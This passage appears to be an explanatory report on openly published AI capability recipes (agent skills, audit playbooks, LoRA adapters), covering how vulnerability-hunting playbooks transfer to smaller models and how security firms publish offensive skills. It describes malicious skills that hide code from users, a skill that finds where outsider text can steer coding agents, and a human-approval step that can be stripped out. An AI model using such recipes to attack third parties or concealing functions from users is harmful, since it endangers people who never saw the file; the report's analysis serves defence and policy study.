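# Open publication of reusable AI capability recipes and the risk of misuse

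## What a capability recipe is and where it is published

A capability recipe is a reusable file, in text or in model weights, that raises an existing AI model's performance on a kind of task. For example, the Security Lab at GitHub, a public site for sharing code, publishes taskflows, which are written audit procedures for finding security flaws in software. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, anyone with a licence for Copilot, the company's AI coding service, can open the taskflows' repository, start a cloud workspace and type one command followed by the name of the project to examine. The prompts in the taskflows then go to a language model, and the run ends with a table that has a check mark for each suspected vulnerability. A medium-sized project might take an hour or two. Someone still has to judge the flagged rows, but the user does not need to know how to search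 for such flaws, because the files contain that knowledge.

People publish recipes for many tasks, from filling in forms to tidying up code. Some recipes are useful to attackers as well as defenders, since a procedure for finding a security flaw in a program works the same way whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. These recipes are called dual-use, and they raise the question of whether authors should publish them openly, withhold them or release them in stages.

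### Model, harness and recipe

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities into three parts. The model is the trained network that reads code and reasons about it. The harness is the software around the model, such as OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenCode. It provides files, tools and a sealed-off place to run commands, and it manages which information stays available to the model during a long job. On this account, the harness does not supply the third part, the audit procedure, which covers matters such as where to look first, when to stop searching and start testing a suspicion, and how much evidence a finding needs before the agent reports it.

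Other researchers include the handling of prompts in the harness. *Evo²* (2026), a paper on a system that trains a model to improve harnesses, defines a harness as the program that manages an agent's "prompts, tools, context, and control flow". The narrower definition is more useful for discussing publication, because the procedure is the part that one person can post and a stranger can use, provided the stranger already has a model and a harness.

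OpenHack, a project from the Dutch security firm Hadrian, shows that a method can be kept separate from the model and harness that run it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenHack*, Hadrian packaged its method of vulnerability research as a workspace of plain files under the permissive MIT licence, and several different harnesses can run it. The harness provides the model, the terminal, access to the code and a point at which a human approves the next step. The files contain everything specific to the method, such as the scenario prompts and the triage decisions.

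### Kinds of recipe

The simplest recipe is a prompt, which is text that a user or developer gives the model before it starts work. A playbook is a written procedure that an agent follows, kept outside the model and its software. The two playbooks that Wang and colleagues had AI agents write are 1,616 and 2,177 lines long.

A skill is a packaged folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, define a skill formally by six components:

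- an activation condition
- instructions
- constraints on where the skill applies
- the tools it may use
- a policy for carrying out the steps
- the effects it should have

A skill differs from a prompt mainly in its activation condition, a function that takes the agent's current state and goal and returns 1 (load the skill) or 0 (leave it on the disk). A standing instruction to format every answer the same way is a prompt, and it takes up room in the model's input on every turn. A procedure for reworking the components of a web page is a skill if the agent loads it only when it encounters that sort of code.

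Badhe and colleagues also distinguish skills from tools. A connection to a search engine is a tool, and it becomes a skill once someone bundles it with steps for handling a timeout and falling back on archived pages. Playbooks and skills overlap more than the definitions suggest, since an author can put a playbook into a skill folder unchanged.

An execution adapter is a short text added to a playbook so that a different model can follow it. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the new model receives the original playbook and then the adapter, as two labelled sections of its input. The adapter starts empty and has a maximum length. It gives guidance only where the new model strays from the procedure, and the playbook stays unchanged.

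A LoRA adapter is a different sort of object despite the shared word. It consists of weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, and most of those numbers sit in large matrices. Conventional fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves each original matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

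W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, a small number called the rank.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A holds as many again, so the adapter for this matrix has 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original. BA can express only changes of rank 8 or lower, and the method relies on the hypothesis that the change a task requires is about that simple. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the trained numbers to roughly 18 million. Someone who publishes a LoRA adapter uploads only the small matrices, and whoever downloads them supplies the base model.

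### Which models a recipe fits

Text can be used with different models. Wang and colleagues point out that a playbook loads into any compatible agent and that switching to another base model requires no retraining, whereas fine-tuning produces weights tied to one architecture. The formula shows why a LoRA adapter is tied to its base model. If another model's matrices have different dimensions, W + BA cannot be computed. Even if the dimensions match, BA is a correction to weights that the other model does not have.

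A text that can be moved may not work equally well everywhere. Wang and colleagues caution that their playbooks suit the particular model versions that produced them, and that a provider's unannounced update could make a playbook less effective.

The type of model also determines who can block a recipe's use. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, and the provider can refuse requests, monitor them and ban users. Text recipes work with both types, but a downloaded LoRA adapter has to be added to a model's weights, which in practice means an open-weight model. GitHub's taskflows, run as GitHub describes, use models through Copilot, so GitHub can cut off a user who abuses them. No provider can do that to someone who gives a similar procedure to an open-weight model on their own computer.

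### The Agent Skills format

Most of the text recipes that researchers have counted use one format, Agent Skills, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing at least one text file, SKILL.md, which opens with a required name and description.

An agent loads the folder in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a task seems to match, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, which may point to other files that the agent opens only if it needs them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form. The agent can run the script without reading the script or the PDF into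 its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Because the agent loads only what it needs, the material in a skill can be, in Anthropic's words, "effectively unbounded", and a 2,000-line playbook takes up almost no context until a task requires it.

Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. In *Agent Skills*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified, with a metadata field in which any program may store its own properties. Because the specification is so small, there is little to learn, and a person with a text editor can write a valid skill.

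On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred governance of the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up in 2025 with OpenAI and Block (*Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2026). Anthropic handed over the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, led by two of them, David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own account, a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the project, and the specification carries open licences (Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0).

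More than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format by then, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so a skill written for one company's agent also reaches its competitors' users. The proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills. The foundation is not a publisher, since Anthropic's list of what it donated contains no collection of skills and anyone can use the standard without joining. Authors and the sites that host their work still make the decisions about individual files.

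### Code hosts and registries

Those sites are either code hosts or registries. A code host is a public site for sharing code or model files. GitHub holds most of the text recipes, and Hugging Face is a common home for model weights, including LoRA adapters. A registry is a public catalogue from which agents or their users install skills. Many registries store no files of their own. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered skills from three registries and from GitHub, and had 238,180 distinct skills after removing duplicates. They found that GitHub hosts most of the skills and the registries mainly help people find them, except for ClawHub, which stores its own.

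| Source | Skills listed | Skills downloaded | Left after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 32,896 | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| Skills.sh | 79,735 | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub | 142,824 | 136,095 | 91,583 |

The Skills.sh row shows more downloads than listings because the researchers also collected unlisted skills from the repositories that the registry pointed to. The registries also still listed 21,800 skills that had disappeared from their repositories.

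Most of the public skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected consist of written instructions, with whatever knowledge their authors put into them, and contain no program code. The share of skills that included a script ranged from 11.8% to 15.7% on GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, and was 44.1% on ClawHub.

Other counts are higher. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 296,051 candidate skill files on GitHub alone by late April 2026, even though the search covered only repositories with more than three stars (users' bookmarks) and some recent activity. Requiring more than three recorded edits per file and removing duplicates left 84,200. The study also found that most skills received little maintenance after being posted. In October 2026 Anthropic put the total at 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installed, without saying how it treated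 copies. The methods differ too much for these figures to show growth over time, but they do show that a new recipe joins a very large public stock and that software for installing it is already widely used.

### Malicious recipes and dual-use recipes

A malicious recipe is built to harm the person who installs it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill disguised as a calculator, with hidden code that opens the user's machine to an attacker. This is dangerous because an installed skill typically runs with all of the user's privileges. From a January 2026 snapshot of 98,380 skills in two registries, the researchers ran the suspicious ones in isolation, watched what they did and confirmed 157 as malicious.

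A dual-use recipe can do exactly what its description promises for the person who installs it. Any victim is then a third party who has never seen the file. The dispute over open publication is about this harm, and the defences against malicious skills do little to prevent it. Liu and colleagues define malice by behaviour such as stealing credentials, sending data out without permission or concealing functions. A well-written procedure for finding exploitable flaws need not do any of these things, so a scanner can correctly pass it as safe to install.

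The harm a recipe does depends on its marginal uplift, which is the success it adds beyond what the same user could achieve with everything else available. A procedure that only restates what a capable model already does unprompted has almost no uplift, even if its subject is alarming. Authors who expect the uplift to be large can withhold the file or choose a staged release, which means publishing it in parts, to selected users first, or after a delay.

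## How a recipe carries capability from one model to another

The most detailed test of whether a recipe can carry capability from a strong model to a weaker one comes from security auditing. Wang and colleagues built EvoHunt, a system in which AI agents write audit playbooks by trial and error, and gave the playbooks to two much smaller models, both of which then found more vulnerabilities. Recipes also transferred in most studies of other tasks, although the benefit varied a great deal with the model and the recipe.

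### How EvoHunt writes a playbook

EvoHunt starts with an empty playbook and a large set of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. Three agents work in turn, using fixed prompts that the researchers wrote by hand:

1. The discovery agent follows the current playbook, examines a copy of the vulnerable software in a sealed-off environment and reports what it finds, with evidence.
2. The evaluation agent compares that report with the official description of the vulnerability, which the discovery agent never sees. It produces a score and an account of what went wrong.
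3. The revision agent edits the playbook to prevent similar failures. Its edits should be general guidance, without project names or details of particular flaws.

An edit that looks sensible can still make the playbook worse, so EvoHunt tests each edit before keeping it. It runs the best version so far and the newly edited version on the same batch of cases, which contains up to ten new cases and a few repeats from earlier batches, and keeps the version with the higher score. Finding the right flaw counts for 70% of the score and reproducing it for 30%. The revision agent then edits the version that was kept, and EvoHunt compares the two on the next batch.

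The model and the harness stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the text. Wang and colleagues ran the process once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness and once with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in OpenCode. The two runs cost about $1,400 in subscriptions. The researchers froze the playbooks after 38 accepted revisions in each run.

### Adapting the playbook to a weaker model

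In the paper, "teachers" are the models that wrote the playbooks and "students" are the models that received them. One student, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion weights. The other, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. GLM-5.1 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion at a time.

Each student received a frozen playbook and its own execution adapter, a piece of extra text. EvoHunt wrote the adapter by running the student on training cases and looking for recurring departures from the playbook. It kept a new version of the adapter if the student's score on a small set of validation cases did not drop by more than a set tolerance.

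Wang and colleagues define three measures of transfer. If S is the score on the test cases, then:

- direct gain = S(student with playbook) − S(student with empty playbook)
- adapted gain = S(student with playbook and adapter) − S(student with empty playbook)
- residual gap = S(teacher with playbook) − S(student with playbook and adapter)

The direct gain is the improvement a stranger would get by downloading the playbook and using it unchanged. Subtracting it from the adapted gain gives the adapter's contribution. The residual gap is the part of the teacher's advantage that the text did not transfer. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the model and the harness.

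The paper gives results only for the playbook and adapter together, without reporting the direct gain or the adapter's share. This leaves a gap in the evidence on publication, because someone who downloads a playbook may have no adapter for their model and would have to make one.

### What the playbooks changed

The cases came from GitHub's database of advisories, which are public notices describing known vulnerabilities. EvoHunt learned from 813 advisories published from January 2023 to December 2025, and the test used 371 from January to April 2026. All described vulnerabilities of high or critical severity that could be reproduced on a local machine. The researchers barred agents from looking up information about the target and checked the agents' logs for violations.

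An agent's finding counted as a match only if it identified the same component and underlying cause as the advisory. The agent could support the finding with a full exploit that showed the security consequence, a demonstration that the faulty code could be reached, or reasoning alone.

| Model | Playbook | Matches without → with | Full exploits without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | its own | 6 → 23 | 4 → 23 |
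| GLM-5.1 | its own | 36 → 42 | 18 → 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM, with adapter | 9 → 24 | 8 → 15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT, with adapter | 9 → 19 | 8 → 17 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM, with adapter | 4 → 17 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT, with adapter | 4 → 7 | 4 → 3 |

The 27B student matched 9 advisories without a playbook, while its teacher, GLM-5.1 with the GLM playbook, matched 42, a difference of 33. With the same playbook and its adapter, the student matched 24. Using matches as the score, the adapted gain is 24 − 9 = 15 and the residual gap is 42 − 24 = 18. A text file and its adapter therefore closed 15 matches of the 33-match difference, or 45%, for a model with about 4% as many weights as its teacher.

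In the paper's case-by-case list, 10 of the student's 24 matches are vulnerabilities that the teacher missed, and the other 14 are also among the teacher's 42. The student also missed 7 of the 9 vulnerabilities it had found without help, so it gained 22 matches and lost 7. If the playbook made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. GLM-5.1's own improvement is much less certain, because it gained 26 matches and lost 20, which could easily be chance.

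Full exploits rose less than matches for both students when they used the GLM playbook. With the GPT playbook, the A3B student's matches rose from 4 to 7, but its full exploits fell from 4 to 3. A user who needs a working exploit would have gained less from these playbooks than the match counts suggest, and nothing from using the GPT playbook with the A3B student.

In another respect, the match counts are too low, because they exclude real vulnerabilities other than the one in the advisory. The AI judge accepted 218 of the 27B student's findings as serious vulnerabilities when the student had the GLM playbook, compared with 25 when it had no playbook. Of the 218, 24 matched an advisory. Human reviewers examined 27 of the other 194 and classed 26% as false alarms. If that sample is typical, about 140 of the unmatched findings were real, compared with roughly 13 without a playbook. Some may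 be duplicates, since the 371 test cases come from 201 code repositories, but the increase is still large.

### Why the GLM playbook suited the smaller models

Both students did better with the GLM playbook, and the difference was larger for the A3B student, which made 17 matches with it and 7 with the GPT playbook. Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each playbook leaves to the agent's judgement. The GPT playbook has the agent keep a short list of promising areas, decide which to drop and stop once it has a well-supported finding. GPT-5.4 can make those decisions, but a weaker model may drop the wrong area or stop too early.

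The GLM playbook specifies more of the steps. It contains more than thirty reminders to list everything or keep going, and it requires a final check that the finding has the right cause. A model that follows it does not have to plan its own search, but this approach produces more findings to sort through, with less certainty about each one.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, offer a similar account of skills in general. They found that a skill helps a strong model a lot but a weak model only a little, and that the weak model sometimes does worse than with no skill. They hypothesize that the strong model silently fills in steps that the skill's author left out. When they rewrote skills for a particular weak model, its pass rate rose significantly on three benchmarks. The rewritten skills also helped the strong model.

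Some evidence suggests that having a skill matters more than how explicitly it is worded. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, rewrote the skills for 30 tasks in several styles, from general principles to step-by-step checklists, while trying to keep the content the same. Having a skill in any style raised pass rates by 18 to 36 percentage points. Switching from principles to a checklist changed the result by +0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and −6.7 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and neither change was statistically significant.

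Xu and Wu did not test the Qwen students, and their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points. Still, their result suggests another explanation for EvoHunt's findings. The GLM playbook covers a wider range of flaws than the other playbook, and it may have helped the students for that reason rather than because it is more explicit. Wang and colleagues based their explanation on reading the agents' logs and did not run an experiment that could separate the two explanations.

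### Limits of the EvoHunt results

Wang and colleagues produced each playbook in a single run because repeating the process would have cost too much. They call the playbooks "existence proofs" that the method can work, and another run might produce a better or worse file. With only one playbook from each model, the comparison between GLM and GPT is weak evidence about which is the better teacher.

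GPT-5.4 judged every condition, including its own. The researchers checked its verdicts on 1,574 findings for consistency with the scoring rules but did not reread the full record of each run, so some borderline decisions may be wrong. The judge ran the agents' reproduction files before crediting a full exploit, which makes the full-exploit counts harder to dispute than matches based on reasoning alone.

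Absolute success rates were low. GLM-5.1 with its own playbook matched 11.3% of the test advisories, the best result in the study, and the 27B student matched 6.5%. A playbook can also distract an agent from simple flaws. Wang and colleagues estimate that in roughly 2 to 7% of cases, an agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with a full one.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the students' gains. The training data of both Qwen models ended in April 2025, at least eight months before the first test advisory, and each comparison used the same model and harness with and without the playbook.

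### Using a recipe unchanged on another model

Other researchers have measured the direct gain that is missing from the EvoHunt results, though mostly on ordinary office, web and reasoning tasks. *SkillGen* (2026) describes 120 trials in which one model used a skill written by a different model, without adaptation. Compared with using no skill, this raised the model's score by more than 5 percentage points in 42% of the trials and lowered it in 30%.

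Transfer between closely related models is more dependable. *SkillAdam* (2026) refined skills with GPT-5.5 and ran them unchanged on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The small model reached 81% of GPT-5.5's score on average, or 76% with skills from a competing method. These percentages compare total scores, so they include whatever the small model could do without a skill. Skills with a well-defined interface can also transfer between models from different companies. In *SkillCraft* (2026), all four models that used skills created by Claude had a 100% success rate on eight hard tasks, and three of those models came from other developers.

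A good skill does not make a weaker model equal to a stronger one. For *Work2Skill* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each write skills for 64 computer tasks, then tested each model with both sets of skills. In all four combinations, the model scored higher than it did without a skill. Both models did better with GPT-5.5's skills than with Qwen's, but Qwen remained far behind GPT-5.5 whichever skills it used.

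Weaker models sometimes write more useful skills than stronger ones, so writing a useful recipe does not always require a frontier model. On one of the *SkillGen* benchmarks, the most useful skills came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. *WikiSkill* (2026) includes a similar finding, and evidence that stronger models in the Qwen family benefit more from the same skill. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on records from several models reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's records. Records from weaker models were more useful than those from stronger models, perhaps because they contain more mistakes to learn from.

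A general text may work less well for security tasks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) found that a single shared playbook was brittle across varied cybersecurity targets, and that changing the agent's software for each target worked better. EvoHunt's students also improved on a varied set of targets, but they had an adapter and still missed more than nine in ten.

### How much skills help on other tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest controlled comparison. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each combination attempted every task with and without skills that people had selected for it, and automatic tests graded the results. To keep the skills from giving away the answers, the researchers rejected any that contained task-specific file names, numbers or expected outputs.

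With curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, so about a quarter of the failures became successes. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered their scores.

Shorter skills did better than comprehensive documentation, which added 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. This seems at odds with EvoHunt, whose more successful playbook for the students runs to more than 2,000 lines. Testing may explain the difference. EvoHunt kept only the versions that won a contest, whereas a long manual may never have been tested to see whether it helps an agent.

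Li and colleagues also found that scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 8,769 of the benchmark's public trials and found no task with a statistically significant loss. They also identified tasks where the score depended on something other than the skill's usefulness. Removing those tasks reduced the average gain only from 17.6 to 15.3 points by their method of counting.

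Publishing a skill does not ensure that it works or that the people who could use it will find it, and the average public skill probably helps much less than a curated one. *SkillSeek* (2026), a paper about searching large skill catalogues, cites a test of 49 public skills for software engineering in which 39 made no difference to the pass rate and only 7 gave meaningful gains. It also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of tasks with curated skills, but 40.1% when it had to find them itself among 34,000.

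### Whether smaller models gain more

In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) report that smaller models gain more from skills. They generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and ran 19 combinations of model and harness on them, with and without the relevant skill. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, gained 18.9 points out of 100, while the full GPT-5.4 gained 13.9. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 gained 19.7, and its large Opus 4.8 gained 16.2.

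Most of that gain came from following the skill's instructions, such as using the author's preferred command or naming style. The tasks and marking criteria came from the skills, so a model without the skill had no way to know many of those preferences. A second score, for completing the task, is more relevant to misuse. It rose from 85.3 to 93.4 for GPT-5.4 nano and from 92.0 to 96.5 for GPT-5.4. The small model again gained more, though it had more room to improve. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked all the work.

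The pattern does not hold for the weakest models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 66.0 for task completion both with and without skills. In *SkillsBench*, the lowest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also gained the least. GLM-5.1, which is neither small nor among the top scorers without skills, gained the most in that benchmark.

Together these results suggest that a recipe helps most when a model can carry out the steps but does not reliably choose them unaided. A very weak model cannot follow the recipe, and a very strong one may need it less. With skills, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the tasks that Li and colleagues set, slightly more than the 32.7% that GLM-5.1 passed without them, although GLM-5.1 gained more from skills. A good recipe can therefore make up for a modest difference between models, but the evidence does not show that it can make up for a very large one.

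### Adapters that an agent switches on and off

LoRA adapters carry capability in weights instead of text, and they can supply things that are hard to convey in a prompt. But training a model for one task can damage its performance on others. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, tried to avoid this by giving an agent a tool for switching adapters during a job.

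Ge invented two notations by shuffling the symbols and keywords of JSON, a common data format, and Python, a programming language. Ge then trained one adapter for each notation, using 20,000 examples, on the base model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was also one of EvoHunt's students. The model then attempted 200 data-processing tasks that required ordinary notation, invented notation or both.

| Set-up | Tasks passed out of 200 |
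|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 64 |
| One adapter trained on both notations | 0 |
| A fixed rule that switches adapters by file type | 101 |
| The model switches adapters itself | 116 |

The combined adapter had learned the invented notations better than the separate ones, but it failed every task because the model had forgotten ordinary Python and JSON. Switching adapters kept the base model's general abilities available between specialised steps. Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted model that Ge included for reference, passed 75 tasks without adapters.

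The experiment used artificial tasks, two adapters and a single training run, and the model passed only 4 of the 50 tasks that needed both invented notations. It still shows that a user can combine separate adapters for the same base model without training a new one. Ge notes that this could make it easier to attach harmful specialisations to an open model, although full fine-tuning could already add them.

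### Thirteen numbers

Some adapters are so small that they cannot contain much knowledge. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which reduces the trained part of an adapter to a handful of numbers. Ordinary LoRA trains the two matrices B and A in the correction W + BA. TinyLoRA builds the correction out of fixed parts:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

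U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W and represent its most important directions. The P matrices contain random numbers chosen in advance. Training changes only the weights v₁ to vₙ, which scale the fixed matrices. Many layers of the model can share the same few weights.

Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems, from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, the score reached 95%. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. When they trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead, the score reached only 83%.

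Morris and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as the choice of words, and the model is trained to reproduce all of them. A reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns success. Thirteen numbers can therefore hold the information from rewards but not all the detail in written solutions.

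### Adding ability and drawing it out

Twenty-six bytes hold about as much information as 26 letters of plain text, far too little to teach a model arithmetic or how to break down a word problem. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge and that the adapter changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. If so, the adapter draws out ability that the base model gained in training.

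The starting scores support that reading. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from an earlier study with a different set-up, and their 13 numbers raise it to 91.8%. Since identical weights score 76% in one set-up and 88% in another, much of the improvement from 76% to 91% probably comes from drawing out ability the model already had.

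The adapter's 13 numbers also raised the average score across six mathematics tests, several of them much harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so the adapter achieved about two-thirds of that improvement.

How small an adapter can be depends on the base model. Llama, Meta's model family, needed about 500 trained numbers to reach 85% on GSM8K and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers, but caution that all their results concern mathematics.

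Ge's adapters are closer to adding ability. The base model translated none of 50 files into the invented data format without an adapter, and 23 with one. The format's rules were not in the base model's weights, so the adapter had to supply them. But the model could already do the equivalent task in ordinary JSON, so only the notation was new.

Text recipes can do both. In *SkillsBench*, the gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to specialised procedures that are rare in the models' training data, which a skill can supply. On one intrusion-detection task, the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%, which suggests that the skill contained something the models could not work out on their own in the time they had.

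EvoHunt's playbooks supply knowledge and also guide a model in using abilities it already has. Most of their text is reference material about types of flaw, and a small model may not have known all of it. But the test vulnerabilities became public after the playbooks' training period, so the playbooks could not contain the answers. Each student model had to find the flaw by reading unfamiliar code, which it could already do to some degree. The playbook and adapter guided how it searched and what it checked, and in the best case the number of advisories it matched rose from 9 to 24.

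## The case for publishing recipes openly

People who publish security recipes generally accept that the files can help attackers. They argue that openness helps defenders more, for five reasons:

- People can read and check a text recipe, which they cannot do with model weights.
- Researchers cannot properly test a result if the recipe behind it is secret.
- Small organisations cannot afford to develop their own recipes.
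- Secrecy leaves the ability to find flaws with a few firms and states.
- Capable attackers can write their own recipes, so secrecy does little to stop them.

Security companies have made this case in most detail, and several of them publish recipes for attacking computer systems.

### Firms that publish security skills

Trail of Bits, an American security company, had a public collection of skills on GitHub by mid-January 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The collection had 210 stars then and about 8,500 by September, when ethereum.org reviewed its listing, *Trail of Bits Skills Marketplace*. One of the skills, *Agentic Actions Auditor*, checks projects that run AI coding agents automatically on GitHub for places where text from an outsider could reach the agent and steer it. Finding these openings is useful both to project owners who want to close them and to attackers.

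In March 2026, the company's chief executive, Guido, wrote in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that the public collection exists so that the wider community can "validate and improve" the firm's work. Trail of Bits' *Open Source* adds that most security findings recur across the industry, so it is wasteful for each firm to rediscover them. The licence lets anyone reuse the skills for any purpose if they credit the source and share changes on the same terms.

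Trail of Bits keeps some recipes private. Guido counted 201 skills across its public and internal collections. The internal collection includes more than 20 plug-ins (installable packages of skills) that target particular kinds of vulnerability, such as arithmetic errors in programs written in Go.

SpecterOps, another American firm, does red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to test its defences. On 2 September 2026 it released SpecterOps Skills, a free library for security research and red-team work. Hopper (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft*, counted 26 families of plug-ins, 79 skills and 22 definitions of specialised agents in the library. SpecterOps' *Our commitment to community* gives the firm's founding principle as "security strengthens when knowledge flows freely".

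The red-team firm Outflank contributed to the release. According to Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills*, the Trail of Bits collection inspired an Outflank researcher to propose a similar one for offensive security. The researcher thought the task "too large to take on alone", so contacted other firms and learned that SpecterOps had nearly finished one. Outflank then added plug-ins for Cobalt Strike and Outflank C2, two programs that red teams use to control computers they have broken into. One of the skills helps an agent write the profiles that determine what Cobalt Strike's network traffic looks like. Outflank says it published because red-team knowledge is scattered across blogs, tools and conference talks, in forms that an AI agent cannot easily use.

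Both firms set some limits on what goes into the public library, but anyone can download what is there. Hopper lists six principles for maintaining the library and describes a risk review and private disclosure channels. Outflank's commercial toolset helps red teams evade security products, and the firm is reserving that toolset's plug-ins for a private marketplace.

SpecterOps added a different kind of limit to a later release. Sage, introduced in November, is an open-source assistant that plans the steps of a simulated intrusion and waits for a human operator to approve them (Van Tuyl, *Sage*, 2026). The approval step protects a client from the agent's mistakes, but it is a weak barrier to misuse because anyone who has the source code can remove it.

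### An older tradition

These firms were publishing attack tools long before they published skills. BloodHound, launched at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2016, maps the chains of permissions that could take an intruder from an ordinary account to control of a network. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) traces BloodHound to PowerView, an earlier public tool for finding privileged users on Windows networks. Once BloodHound was public, defenders could see the same routes as attackers and decide which to close.

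The fullest statement of the tradition is *A Push Toward Transparency*, by SpecterOps's chief executive (McGuire, 2018). McGuire compares security with medicine, where researchers must open a hypothesis to study and criticism before others accept it. Security firms rarely share their ideas this way because they see them as a competitive advantage. McGuire thinks this secrecy slows the whole field and leaves defenders fighting as isolated teams.

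McGuire's main example is PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. In 2015, people who later worked at SpecterOps released PowerShell Empire, a tool that showed how much an intruder could do with the language. Other public tools followed, and Microsoft then added defences, including a log of the scripts that run on a machine and a way for antivirus software to inspect them. McGuire credits the published tools with helping Microsoft decide what to add, and says PowerShell became less attractive to attackers as a result.

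SpecterOps based its publication rules on this experience. It usually releases attack research as soon as the work is finished, without holding it back to give its own staff an advantage, and includes steps defenders can take immediately. But it reports newly found vulnerabilities to the people responsible for the software first. McGuire also says the firm will not release every idea it has.

Other security professionals have long disputed this practice. In *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blogger answered a critic who argued that releasing attack tools as open source makes criminals more capable and should be stopped by voluntary agreement or regulation. The blogger replied that the debate was old and that the tools serve a vital purpose because they are free and open.

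The PowerShell story is plausible, but it comes from the company whose staff wrote the tools. Neither McGuire nor Frank estimates how many intruders used them, or how soon Microsoft would have acted without them. Microsoft could also build its defences into a product that nearly every potential victim used. By contrast, a recipe for finding flaws in open-source software reveals different weaknesses in thousands of projects, and each project's maintainers have to fix their own.

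### Publishing for reputation

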